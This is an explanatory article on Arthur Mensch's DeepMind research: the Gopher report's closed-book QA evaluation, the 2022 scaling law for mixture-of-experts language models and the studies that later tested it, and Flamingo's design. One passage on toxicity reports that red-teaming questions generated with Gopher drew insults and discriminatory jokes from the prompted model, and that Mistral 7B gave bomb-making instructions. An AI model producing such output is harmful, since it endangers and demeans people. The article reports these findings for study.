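# Arthur Mensch's DeepMind work on Gopher, routed language models and Flamingo, and its link to Mixtral 8x7B

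## Mensch at DeepMind and his part in the Gopher report, 2020 to 2021

Arthur Mensch (born 1992) is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. His doctorate, at the French research institute Inria from 2015 to 2018, was on stochastic optimization for brain imaging. He fitted large models to functional MRI scans using small random batches of data instead of all of it at once. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the École normale supérieure in Paris, largely studying optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. In late 2020 he joined the Paris office of DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. He left in spring 2023 and founded Mistral that May with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix.

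At DeepMind, Mensch co-wrote, among other papers, the report on the language model Gopher (December 2021), a study of how "routed" language models improve with size (February 2022) and the paper on Flamingo, a model that takes in images as well as text (April 2022). Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023, is also a routed model, which raises the question of how much the 2022 study contributed to it. Such questions are hard to answer for papers with dozens of authors, because a name on the title page is weak evidence of who did what. The Gopher report is easier to assess than most because it includes a list of contributions as well as the names of its 80 authors, of whom Mensch is the 45th.

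### What a language model computes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position the model then estimates how likely every possible next token is, given the tokens before it. The product of these estimates is the probability of the whole passage:

$$P(X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid X_{<i})$$

Training means running the model over real text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of how badly a model does is its loss, the average of $-\log P(X_i \mid X_{<i})$ over text that was not in the training set. A trained model can also write text, including answers to questions, by repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text. Users often put a few solved examples before the question to make the task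 clear. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the parameters.

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by a large matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher report (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), describes Gopher, its largest model, as having 80 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and feed-forward blocks four times as wide. That gives roughly 172 billion feed-forward parameters out of 280 billion. Gopher is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters to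 process every token. Making a dense model bigger therefore increases both the memory needed to store it and the computation needed to run it.

The case for making models bigger anyway rested on a finding of 2020. Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers of different sizes and found that, as long as data and training time were not the bottleneck, loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

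$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $N_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers fit to the measurements. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.08, close to the value that Kaplan's group measured, the loss falls by about 17%. The gains are therefore predictable, but each one requires a model ten times larger than the last. OpenAI was the first to rely on this curve at very large scale, with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and DeepMind did the same with Gopher.

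### The Gopher models

Rae and colleagues trained six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The name "Gopher" strictly refers only to the largest. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, about an eighth of what was available in MassiveText, a collection of 2.35 billion mostly English documents that takes up about 10.5 terabytes. They filtered the collection for quality and removed duplicates and documents that overlapped with the tests. Their own selection of web pages supplied 48% of the training text, books 27% and Wikipedia only 2%.

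The six models were trained on the same data and for the same length, so differences between them come from size and the computing that goes with it. But no model falls between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a factor of about 40, so when a skill appears only in the largest model, we can't tell whether it emerged suddenly or developed steadily as size increased.

The team tested the models on 152 tasks. Earlier language models had published results on 124 of these, and Gopher beat the best of those results on 100 (about 81%). It improved most on tasks that require reading or knowledge. On high-school reading comprehension exams, Gopher answered 71.6% of questions correctly, compared with 47.9% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with nearly twice as many parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8%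 for human experts. Forecasters had expected models to reach about 60% between June 2022 and June 2023.

Larger scale helped less with mathematics and logic. Gopher did worse than smaller models in its family on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring a breakthrough in some kinds of reasoning, though they allowed that new abilities might emerge in still larger models.

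In March 2022 another DeepMind team that included Mensch presented Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on most tests with about the same training computation. Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and it has been of historical interest since.

### Closed-book question answering

Mensch's name appears once in the Gopher report's list of contributions, beside Jacob Menick's, under "Closed-book QA". Menick has several other credits, including model parallelism and fine-tuning. Mensch has none for model design, training infrastructure or the dataset. The only work that can be confidently attributed to him is his share of this evaluation, which takes up about a page of a very long appendix.

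In this evaluation, the model answers factual questions with no document to consult, so its correct answers must come from its parameters. Most of the 152 tasks are multiple choice and only require the model to rank the options, but here it has to write the answer. The researchers used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step, and then cut the result at the first comma, final full stop or line break before comparing it with a list of accepted answers. They tested the model on two standard collections, Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google) and TriviaQA (quiz questions), and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt.

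| Model | Natural Questions, 0 examples | Natural Questions, 1 | Natural Questions, 5 | Natural Questions, 64 | TriviaQA, 0 examples | TriviaQA, 1 | TriviaQA, 5 | TriviaQA, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 117M | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 417M | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
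| 1.4B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.1% | 6.5% | 14.2% | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| 7.1B | 6.1% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 16.5% | 19.9% | 31.1% | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| Gopher 280B | 10.1% | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.2% | – | – | – | 57.2% |
| GPT-3 175B | 14.6% | 23.0% | – | 29.9% | 64.2% | 68.0% | – | 71.2% |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

Within the Gopher family, accuracy rises with size in every column, and Rae and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses some of its capacity to memorise facts. The fact-checking results, which other members of the team produced, are consistent with this. Larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from claims that the evidence leaves undecided. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models had more facts but no deeper understanding of misinformation.

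The examples also have a large effect, with a single one raising Gopher's score on Natural Questions from 10.1% to 20.1%. One solved question is unlikely to supply the answer to another, so most of the gain probably comes from showing the model that a short answer is wanted. Gopher still often wrote too much. Asked about the uses of forests, it produced a sensible list that matched none of the accepted answers, and it gave the period of the precession of the Earth's axis as 25,700 years where the accepted answer was 26,000. According to the report, many correct answers were marked wrong, and the percentages are best read as comparisons between models, not as a measure of how much knowledge Gopher had stored.

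Gopher's question-answering results compare poorly with GPT-3's. Rae and colleagues describe the two models as comparable in the few-shot setting. That is fair for Natural Questions, where Gopher scored 28.2% and GPT-3 29.9%, but hard to reconcile with TriviaQA, where Gopher trails by 14 points despite having 60% more parameters. They suspected that training data explained the Natural Questions result, since GPT-3 had seen about 50% more Wikipedia text, but they did not test this or offer the same explanation for TriviaQA. The report's main finding is progress on knowledge-intensive tasks, and the part Mensch worked on is one of the exceptions.

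### Toxic text, and where to deal with it

The Gopher report discusses harm at length. To measure toxicity, the team took about 10,000 sentence openings from the web, had each model continue every one 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Given toxic openings, larger models wrote more toxic continuations, but the effect levelled off at about 7.1 billion parameters. With no opening, toxicity was low and did not grow with model size. Larger models were also better at classifying text as toxic, though still much worse than classifiers built for the job.

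The first result changed when the team began the conversation with a prompt describing Gopher as a respectful and polite assistant, and rewrote the toxic openings as questions from a user. With these changes, toxicity no longer rose with scale. It tended to fall slightly from the 117-million-parameter model upwards, except for the most toxic questions. But in parallel work at DeepMind, Ethan Perez and colleagues used Gopher itself to generate hostile questions, and the prompted model still answered some of them with insults and discriminatory jokes, occasionally mentioning the relevant instruction before breaking it.

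In their discussion, Rae and colleagues say they think developers should deal with some such harms in the first round of training, including leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages. Many others may be better handled "downstream", by fine-tuning, monitoring, staged release and guidelines for the particular application, for three reasons. First, developers rarely retrain large models, so mistakes in the first round are slow to correct. Second, what counts as safe depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, while a translation system may have to reproduce it. Third, the same model may have to both write text and judge it, and a model trained without any toxic text is poor at judging it. They add that whether a given harm is best dealt with downstream is an empirical matter, and that if the downstream fix fails, the mistake stays until someone trains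 a new model.

Within two years Mensch was defending something similar in public. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in autumn 2023 without moderation and would give detailed instructions for making a bomb. "It was not a mistake," he told a conference that October, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He said the best way to achieve safety was to build a model that can answer anything, then instruct it on what it may not answer. He added that responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker", although companies like Mistral should provide tools for adding guardrails.

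A month later he turned this into a claim about law. The European Union was considering rules in its AI Act for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build applications on. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He compared such models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people can write malware in it. In 2024 TIME reported the same position, along with his remark that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models. Elsewhere, and perhaps later, he has been milder about the Act itself, calling it "workable" in MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*.

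Mensch's statements from 2026 are more about his rivals than about the design of the law. In June he said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026), and Mistral made a similar charge in September (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). On 29 September he told CNBC that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said in the same interview that companies need systems to contain AI agents, since agents with many tools can do unexpected things, and that Mistral gives its customers the means to monitor theirs (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). In October he played down apocalyptic risks (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). His subjects at a conference in California on 17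 November appear to have been European sovereignty and Mistral's relations with President Macron (eNCA, *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'*, 2026). Containment and monitoring take place at the point of use, so all this is compatible with the view he held in 2023, but he does not repeat in any of these reports that the law should leave the models themselves alone.

Mensch's statement of November 2023 resembles the Gopher discussion in treating a general model as neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it for a particular purpose, and in leaving much of the safety work until after training. But Rae and colleagues were advising developers on where to spend their effort, and they accepted a share of the responsibility for applications in which others deploy Gopher, while Mensch was arguing about whom the law should bind. His statement also lacks their condition that downstream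 fixes must work. That condition matters more for Mistral than it did for DeepMind, because a company that lets anyone download a model cannot take back a faulty version.

There is no evidence that he got this view from the Gopher report. The report credits eleven people for its discussion section, but not him, and he does not cite the report in any of these statements. By 2023 he also had a more obvious reason to hold the view, because he headed a company that the proposed rules would have covered.

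### After the dense Transformer

Rae and colleagues built Gopher by enlarging an established design. Going further would require either more energy and computing or a more efficient architecture. They called the focus on Transformers of this kind "likely a transitory stage" and named two ways to move beyond it.

One was retrieval, which lets the model look up relevant passages in its training text so that it has less to memorise. A companion paper from DeepMind had just shown that a model with 7 billion parameters could use retrieval to match GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training computation. Sebastian Borgeaud was its first author and Mensch its second, a much more prominent place than he has on the Gopher report. The paper is also closely related to his work on closed-book questions, which measured the kind of memorising that retrieval was meant to reduce.

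The other was the mixture of experts. Most of the computation in training Gopher goes into multiplying by large matrices. Some of the team had tried to reduce this by keeping most of the entries in those matrices at zero, but found no overall gain. A mixture of experts instead splits the matrices into separate blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so a model can have many parameters but use only a small part of them at a time. Google had already built such models at scale. Its Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion parameters but required less computation than Gopher, and its GLaM, with 1.2 trillion, outperformed GPT-3 across 29 language tasks with a third of the training computation. These results did not yet show how large an ordinary dense model would have to be to match one with a given number of experts. Mensch and a smaller group of DeepMind colleagues took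 up that question next.

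## The 2022 scaling law for mixtures of experts

In February 2022, the group published *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022), which fitted one formula to the loss of both dense models and mixtures of experts, so the two can be compared directly. Four of the 26 authors share first authorship: Aidan Clark, Diego de las Casas, Aurelia Guy and Mensch. This gives Mensch a much stronger claim to credit than his 45th place on the Gopher report. But the paper has no list of contributions, and the four names are in alphabetical order, so his part can't be separated from that of the other three.

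### The routed layer

The paper's term for a mixture of experts is "routing network". To build one, the group took an ordinary Transformer and replaced every second feed-forward block with $E$ versions of that block, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small component called the router takes in a token's vector and picks the one expert that will process the token. If $f_i$ is the $i$-th expert and $\rho(x)$ is the number of the expert picked for the vector $x$, the layer outputs $f_{\rho(x)}(x)$. A router can also pick several experts per token, in which case the layer adds up their outputs. $K$ is the number of experts picked.

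Each token goes to only some of the experts, and the rest take up memory but no computation. A mixture of experts therefore has two sizes, the number of active parameters used on any one token ($N$) and the total number stored ($P$). In a dense model they are equal. The largest model in the main experiments had 1.3 billion active parameters and 24 layers, 12 of them routed, with about 34 million parameters in each feed-forward block. With 512 experts in each routed layer, it had roughly 200 billion parameters in total. Processing a token still took about as much computation as in the dense 1.3-billion-parameter model, plus a small amount to run the routers.

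### Three ways to choose an expert

Routers are hard to train because training works by small adjustments, but a choice between experts is all or nothing. They also need to spread tokens fairly evenly. The experts are spread over many chips, and if most tokens go to a few experts, some chips run out of memory while others do little. During training, Clark and colleagues gave each expert room for twice its average share of tokens, and any tokens beyond that skipped the layer. They compared three kinds of router.

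Sinkhorn-BASE learns its choices. The router computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each token $i$ and expert $j$ and converts a token's scores into probabilities. The layer then multiplies the chosen expert's output by that expert's probability. The multiplier can change smoothly, so the router gets a training signal, if an indirect one. To keep the load even, the method also solves for a table $\Pi$ that says how much of each of the $T$ tokens in a batch should go to each expert:

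$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, s_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = \frac{1}{E}$$

The first sum favours experts with high scores. The second spreads the assignments out, which makes the problem quick to solve. The constraints give every token the same weight and every expert the same load. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this optimal transport problem by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table until both sets of totals nearly meet the constraints. Each token then goes to the expert with the largest entry in its row. The earlier BASE method balanced the load with a matching algorithm that ran inefficiently on the chips used for training. The Sinkhorn version runs efficiently on them and adds only 1% to 3% to a model's computation. With this version, larger models became unstable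 until the team shuffled the tokens before balancing them. The team suspected that the balancing step had been leaking information about later tokens to earlier ones.

No evidence shows whether Mensch introduced this step. He may well have, since he had spent his postdoctoral years largely on optimal transport, but Wouter Kool and two colleagues had the same idea independently at about the same time.

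The second method, a fixed hash, involves no learning. Every token in the vocabulary has a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by $E$ determines the expert. A token therefore goes to the same expert in every context, and experts assigned common tokens are overloaded.

The third method uses reinforcement learning to choose experts. The reward for a choice is higher when the model then gives the correct next token a higher probability. As far as the team knew, nobody had tried this on large Transformer language models. It worked about as well as Sinkhorn-BASE in small models but was much more sensitive to its settings.

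### Building the law

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models on the same text collection as Gopher. They combined the three methods with six base sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and nine numbers of experts, from 2 to 512, and added dense models for comparison. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens.

For the dense models, Kaplan's power law fitted well. In logarithms (base 10 throughout) it is a straight line, $\log L = a \log N + d$, and the slope was −0.078, against −0.076 in Kaplan's work. The simplest way to include experts is to add a second power law:

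$$\log L = a \log N + b \log E + d$$

When the team fitted $b$ separately at each model size, its value changed with size. With Sinkhorn-BASE it went from −0.035 at 15 million parameters to −0.019 at 1.3 billion, so a tenfold increase in experts lowers the loss by about 8% in the smaller model and 4% in the larger. A formula with a single $b$ predicts the same percentage reduction at every size. It therefore predicts too low a loss for large models with many experts, and it missed some of the measured losses by more than 0.2.

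Because $b$ is roughly linear in $\log N$, the fix is to add a term proportional to the product of the two logarithms. This reduced the typical error on held-out models by about a third.

The last step deals with very small and very large numbers of experts, where the power law fits less well. With only a few experts, fixed overheads hide some of the benefit, and with hundreds the returns diminish. The team therefore replaced $E$ with a transformed number $\hat{E}$:

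$$\hat{E} = \frac{E_{\text{max}}\,(s + E - 1)}{E_{\text{max}} + s + E - 1} \qquad \text{with} \quad s = \frac{E_{\text{start}}\,E_{\text{max}}}{E_{\text{max}} - E_{\text{start}}}$$

With one expert, $\hat{E}$ equals $E_{\text{start}}$, and as experts are added it approaches $E_{\text{max}}$ but never reaches it. For Sinkhorn-BASE, 128 experts count as 91, and 512 count as only 195. The complete law is

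$$\log L = a \log N + b \log \hat{E} + c \log N \log \hat{E} + d$$

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $E_{\text{start}}$ | $E_{\text{max}}$ | Size beyond which experts stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn-BASE | −0.082 | −0.108 | 0.009 | 1.104 | 1.847 | 314 | 937 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.083 | −0.126 | 0.012 | 1.111 | 1.880 | 470 | 85 billion |
| Fixed hash | −0.087 | −0.136 | 0.012 | 1.157 | 4.175 | 478 | 83 billion |

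The most important coefficient is $c$. The effect of experts on the loss is $b + c \log N$, where $b$ is negative and $c$ positive, so $c$ measures how much of the benefit disappears with each tenfold increase in model size. If $c$ were zero, experts would help a large model as much as a small one, and Clark and colleagues named this as the goal for future routing methods. Sinkhorn-BASE has the lowest $c$ of the three methods and had the lowest loss at every size. The transform $\hat{E}$ has much weaker support than $c$, since it barely improved the fit within the tested range.

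These coefficients apply to models that use one expert per token in every second layer. To cover other designs, the team rewrote the law in terms of $F$, the computation needed to process an input, and $B = P/F$, the number of stored parameters per unit of computation:

$$\log L = a \log F + b \log \hat{B} + c \log F \log \hat{B} + d$$

They then varied $K$ between 1, 2 and 4, and routed a quarter, half or all of the feed-forward blocks. In the new variables the results nearly coincided, with a slight deviation when only a quarter of the blocks were routed. So two models with the same computation per token and the same total size should reach about the same loss, whether they use one expert per token or four. A higher $K$ lowers the loss but takes more computation, and for a given amount of computation $K=1$ was always among the best choices.

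### The effective parameter count

The law answers the question that the Gopher report had left open. The effective parameter count $\bar{N}$ of a mixture of experts is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal and solving gives

$$\log \bar{N} = \frac{(a + c \log \hat{E}) \log N + b\,(\log \hat{E} - \log E_{\text{start}})}{a + c \log E_{\text{start}}}$$

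For a Sinkhorn-BASE model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts, $\log N$ is 6.70 and $\hat{E}$ is 91, which makes the numerator −0.614 and the denominator −0.0796. Dividing them gives 7.71, the logarithm of about 52 million. Clark and colleagues give 55 million, and the small gap probably comes from rounding in the published coefficients. The model should therefore perform about as well as a dense one ten times its active size, but this is a prediction because the smallest model they trained had 15 million parameters.

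The count also depends on what the model has to predict. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts has a count of 370 million on text like its training data, 284 million on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage), and 535 million on The Pile (a mixed collection of text).

The law also predicts a size limit beyond which adding experts would make a model worse. The limit is where the benefit of experts, $b + c \log N$, reaches zero, at $\log N = -b/c$. This gives the limits in the table, which imply that no Sinkhorn-BASE model, however many experts it had, could beat a dense model with 937 billion parameters. The team warned that a change in the second decimal place of $b$ can move the limit by orders of magnitude. Even calculating from the rounded coefficients puts the limit for the fixed hash at about 215 billion instead of 83 billion. As a check, the team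 trained one reinforcement-learning model with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts, over five times the largest size in the main experiments, and it clearly beat its dense counterpart. If $b$ had been weaker by 0.01, the limit would have been 9 billion, and the experts should have given little benefit at that size.

Their advice to practitioners was more cautious than the limits. They recommended using experts in any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, the largest size in the main experiments. They also recommended Sinkhorn-BASE as the default routing method, 64 or 128 experts, $K=1$, and routing between half and all of the feed-forward blocks.

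### Whether the gains really shrink

Because every run used 130 billion tokens, the larger models got less training for their size. The smallest had more than 8,000 tokens per active parameter and the largest about 100. At the predicted limit of 937 billion parameters, there would be one token for every seven parameters. Chinchilla, which came a month later, was trained on twenty tokens per parameter. Nobody would sensibly train a model that size on so little text, so the limit has little bearing on models that people would actually build.

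Clark and colleagues knew about the problem. In an appendix, they trained 15-million-parameter hash models for four times as long. This lowered the loss of the version with 512 experts by another 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the dense version. They cautioned that their coefficients held only at 130 billion tokens and expected the limits to rise with more training.

Two years later a group based mainly in Warsaw tested this directly. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained over 100 models on between 16 and 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which the 2022 study had kept equal to an ordinary feed-forward block. Their "granularity" $G$ is the number of smaller experts into which they split each full-sized one. Each token then goes to $G$ of these small experts, so the number of active parameters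 stays the same, but the router has more combinations to choose from. With $D$ for the number of training tokens, they fitted

$$L = (a + g\,G^{-\gamma})\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c$$

where $N$ is now the total parameter count and the other letters are new constants. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.147 for mixtures and 0.127 for dense models, so extra tokens lower the loss faster in a mixture. If the number of tokens is fixed while the models grow, both kinds end up badly undertrained, and at some size the dense model comes out ahead. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this is why the 2022 law predicted a limit. When they chose size, training length and granularity to suit each budget, the advantage of mixtures grew. A mixture trained with $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations would match a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and at $10^{25}$ operations the factor would exceed 40.

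The explanation is convincing, but the factors of 20 and 40 are less so. The group's largest mixture had 3.7 billion parameters, of which fewer than 100 million were active by the group's own way of counting. That active count is less than a tenth of the largest size in the 2022 experiments, and a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations is very far outside the range tested.

Three studies from 2025 used larger models, and all found that the advantage lasts when training length can vary. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, by Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025), fixed the total training computation and varied the share of inactive experts. Sparser models had lower loss, and the benefit did not diminish at larger budgets. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they used less computation per token and could train on more tokens. This holds only if memory is unlimited.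 When the researchers also fixed the total size, too much sparsity made models that were small for their budget worse.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, from much the same group as the 2024 paper, kept the most of the 2022 law. They fitted over 280 runs, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, to the formula

$$L = m N^{\mu} + n D^{\nu} + c$$

in which four of the quantities depend on the number of experts. For the model's size, $m = a\hat{E}^{\delta}$ and $\mu = \alpha + \gamma \ln \hat{E}$. For the training tokens, $n = b\hat{E}^{\omega}$ and $\nu = \beta + \zeta \ln \hat{E}$. The first term is the 2022 law written without logarithms, including its $\hat{E}$. The second gives training tokens the same treatment, and the third is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the data. Ludziejewski and colleagues started from the assumption that the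 benefit of experts shrinks as models grow if the number of tokens is fixed, as the 2022 study found, and grows with more tokens if the size is fixed. So they accepted the original observation about shrinking gains but not the conclusion that there is a size beyond which experts are useless. For a budget of $10^{20}$ operations their formula recommends a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens, or a mixture of 32 experts with 669 million active parameters and 24.9 billion tokens. The mixture reaches the lower loss.

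They did find another limit, which comes from memory. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the best number of experts falls from 16 at a budget of $10^{22}$ operations to 8 at $10^{23}$, and at $10^{24}$ a dense model is best. At smaller budgets, mixtures can outperform dense models even when memory is scarce. In a test with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training computation, mixtures of two and four experts both beat the dense model.

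The most direct large-scale test came from Ant Group's Ling team. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and measured how many times more computation a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture. This factor grew with the training budget, the opposite of what the 2022 limits would suggest. Tian and colleagues also attribute the discrepancy to the fixed number of tokens. They then trained a mixture with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The mixture averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model, with less than a seventh of the computation. This is better evidence than the 2024 extrapolation, and it suggests a smaller advantage,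 usually below a factor of ten.

The saturation in $E$ has held up better than the limit on $N$. Tian and colleagues applied the 2022 transform to the share of experts in use. In their fit, it adds about 0.016 to that share, so the gains flatten once fewer than about one expert in 60 is active. That is close to the 2022 advice of 64 or 128 experts with $K=1$. The advice to use only one expert per token has held up less well, because it assumed full-sized experts. The Ling team's mixture sends each token to 12 small experts out of 384, plus one that processes every token.

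Models with equal loss may not be equally capable. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the Ling mixture scored 35.7 and the dense model scored 48.0, though the mixture did better on other tests of logic and on most of the mathematics tests.

Work from 2026 mostly refines these findings. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the Apple formula to new runs and again found a lower loss for sparser models at all five budgets tested. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and varied training length from 100 to 500 billion tokens. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports 1,800 runs in which the best learning rate and batch size depended on the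 share of active parameters. The 2022 study used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule throughout its main experiments, so some of its models were probably better tuned than others. It is unclear how much this affected $c$.

The later formulas also have limits. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) refitted the 2025 joint law to multilingual text and found that it predicted loss less accurately than a law designed for such text. More seriously, mixtures need more training text to keep their advantage, and the supply of new text is finite. Reusing old text doesn't fully solve this because, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixtures overfit more than dense models when text is repeated.

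## Flamingo: adding vision to a frozen language model, 2022

In April 2022, two months after the study of routed models, DeepMind published *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), which Mensch co-authored. *Flamingo* connected an image encoder to an already trained language model, so that users could put pictures and videos into a prompt along with text. The language model was dense, and the design did not use mixtures of experts.

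Most vision systems of the time needed fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP (2021) avoided this, but they only score how well an image matches a piece of text. They can sort photographs into known categories but can't write captions or answer open questions. GPT-3 and Gopher could already pick up a written task from a few examples in the prompt, and the Flamingo team wanted the same for images. A user would show two pictures with captions and then a third picture, and the model would write the missing caption.

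### From an image to 64 tokens

The image encoder is a convolutional network with 435 million parameters. The team trained it by the same method as CLIP, together with a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training pushes the vectors of a matching image and text closer together. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $V_i$ and text vectors $L_i$, the loss for finding the image that belongs to each text is

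$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\beta\, L_i^{\top} V_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\beta\, L_i^{\top} V_j)}$$

where $\beta$ is a learned number. The team added the equivalent loss for finding the text that belongs to each image. It then discarded the text encoder and froze the image encoder, meaning that later training left its parameters alone.

The encoder's output is a grid of vectors, and a video can produce several thousand of them. A component called the Perceiver Resampler, a six-layer Transformer with 194 million parameters, reduces them to 64 "visual tokens". It does this with attention, which compares each query vector with a set of key vectors and returns an average of the corresponding value vectors, weighted by how well the keys match:

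$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The result has one row per query, however many keys there are. The Resampler's queries come from 64 vectors learned in training, so it always produces 64 tokens. The team trained it on video clips of eight frames, one per second, and later gave it 30 frames at three per second by interpolating its time embeddings.

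### Cross-attention and the gate

The largest Flamingo uses Chinchilla as its language model and keeps it frozen too. The team inserted 12 new blocks between Chinchilla's 80 layers, one before every seventh layer starting with the first. Each has a cross-attention layer, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the visual tokens, and then a feed-forward block. For text vectors $y$ and visual tokens $v$, a new block computes

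$$y' = y + \tanh(\alpha_1)\,\text{CrossAttention}(y, v)$$

$$y'' = y' + \tanh(\alpha_2)\,\text{FeedForward}(y')$$

The gates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are learned numbers that start at 0. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, $y'' = y$ when training starts, and the model's output is exactly Chinchilla's. Without the gates, new layers with random parameters would disrupt the vectors that the frozen layers were trained to process. The slope of $\tanh$ is steepest at 0, so training can open the gates quickly, and in the smallest Flamingo they opened at every layer. Training changed only the new blocks and the Resampler, about 10 billion of the 80 billion parameters, but still took 15 days on 1,536 of Google's TPU chips.

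Flamingo predicts text as Gopher does, except that each token also depends on the images before it. A prompt with 32 images carries $32 \times 64 = 2{,}048$ visual tokens, but each text token attends directly only to the 64 from the latest image. Information about earlier images still reaches it through the language model's ordinary attention to the text that followed them. Chinchilla's training sequences were at most 2,048 tokens long, so 32 images placed directly in the text would have left no room for words. With cross-attention, they take up almost none of that space. Attending to one image at a time also lets the model handle more images than the maximum of five per sequence used in training.

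### The training data

The most important data came from 43 million web pages, with 185 million images kept in their original places in the text. These pages resemble few-shot prompts because images and related text alternate. But it's often unclear whether a passage describes the image before it or the one after, so the team paired text with the preceding image half the time and the following image the other half. This worked slightly better than always choosing the same side.

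The team also used 1.8 billion images with the short descriptions that websites attach to them, 312 million images with longer and better captions, and 27 million short videos with captions. In the combined loss, the web pages had a weight of 1.0, each image collection 0.2 and the videos 0.03. In a small test of the image encoder, training on the 312 million images gave 40.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, compared with 35.2% for the 1.8 billion.

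The team removed near-copies of test images from the image-caption collections but not from the web pages. A later check of the pages against six of the test collections found 125 exact duplicates, too few to matter much.

### Results in 2022

Alayrac and colleagues tested the model on 16 tasks, including captioning, answering questions about images and videos, and detecting hateful memes. They used only five of these to make design decisions, so the other 11 are a fairer test. With as few as four examples, the 80-billion-parameter model beat every earlier system that used few or no examples on all 16 tasks. With 32 examples, it also beat the best fine-tuned systems on six tasks, using about a thousandth of their task-specific data. One table caption gives the number as seven, probably because it counts a test of unusual actions for which there were no fine-tuned results.

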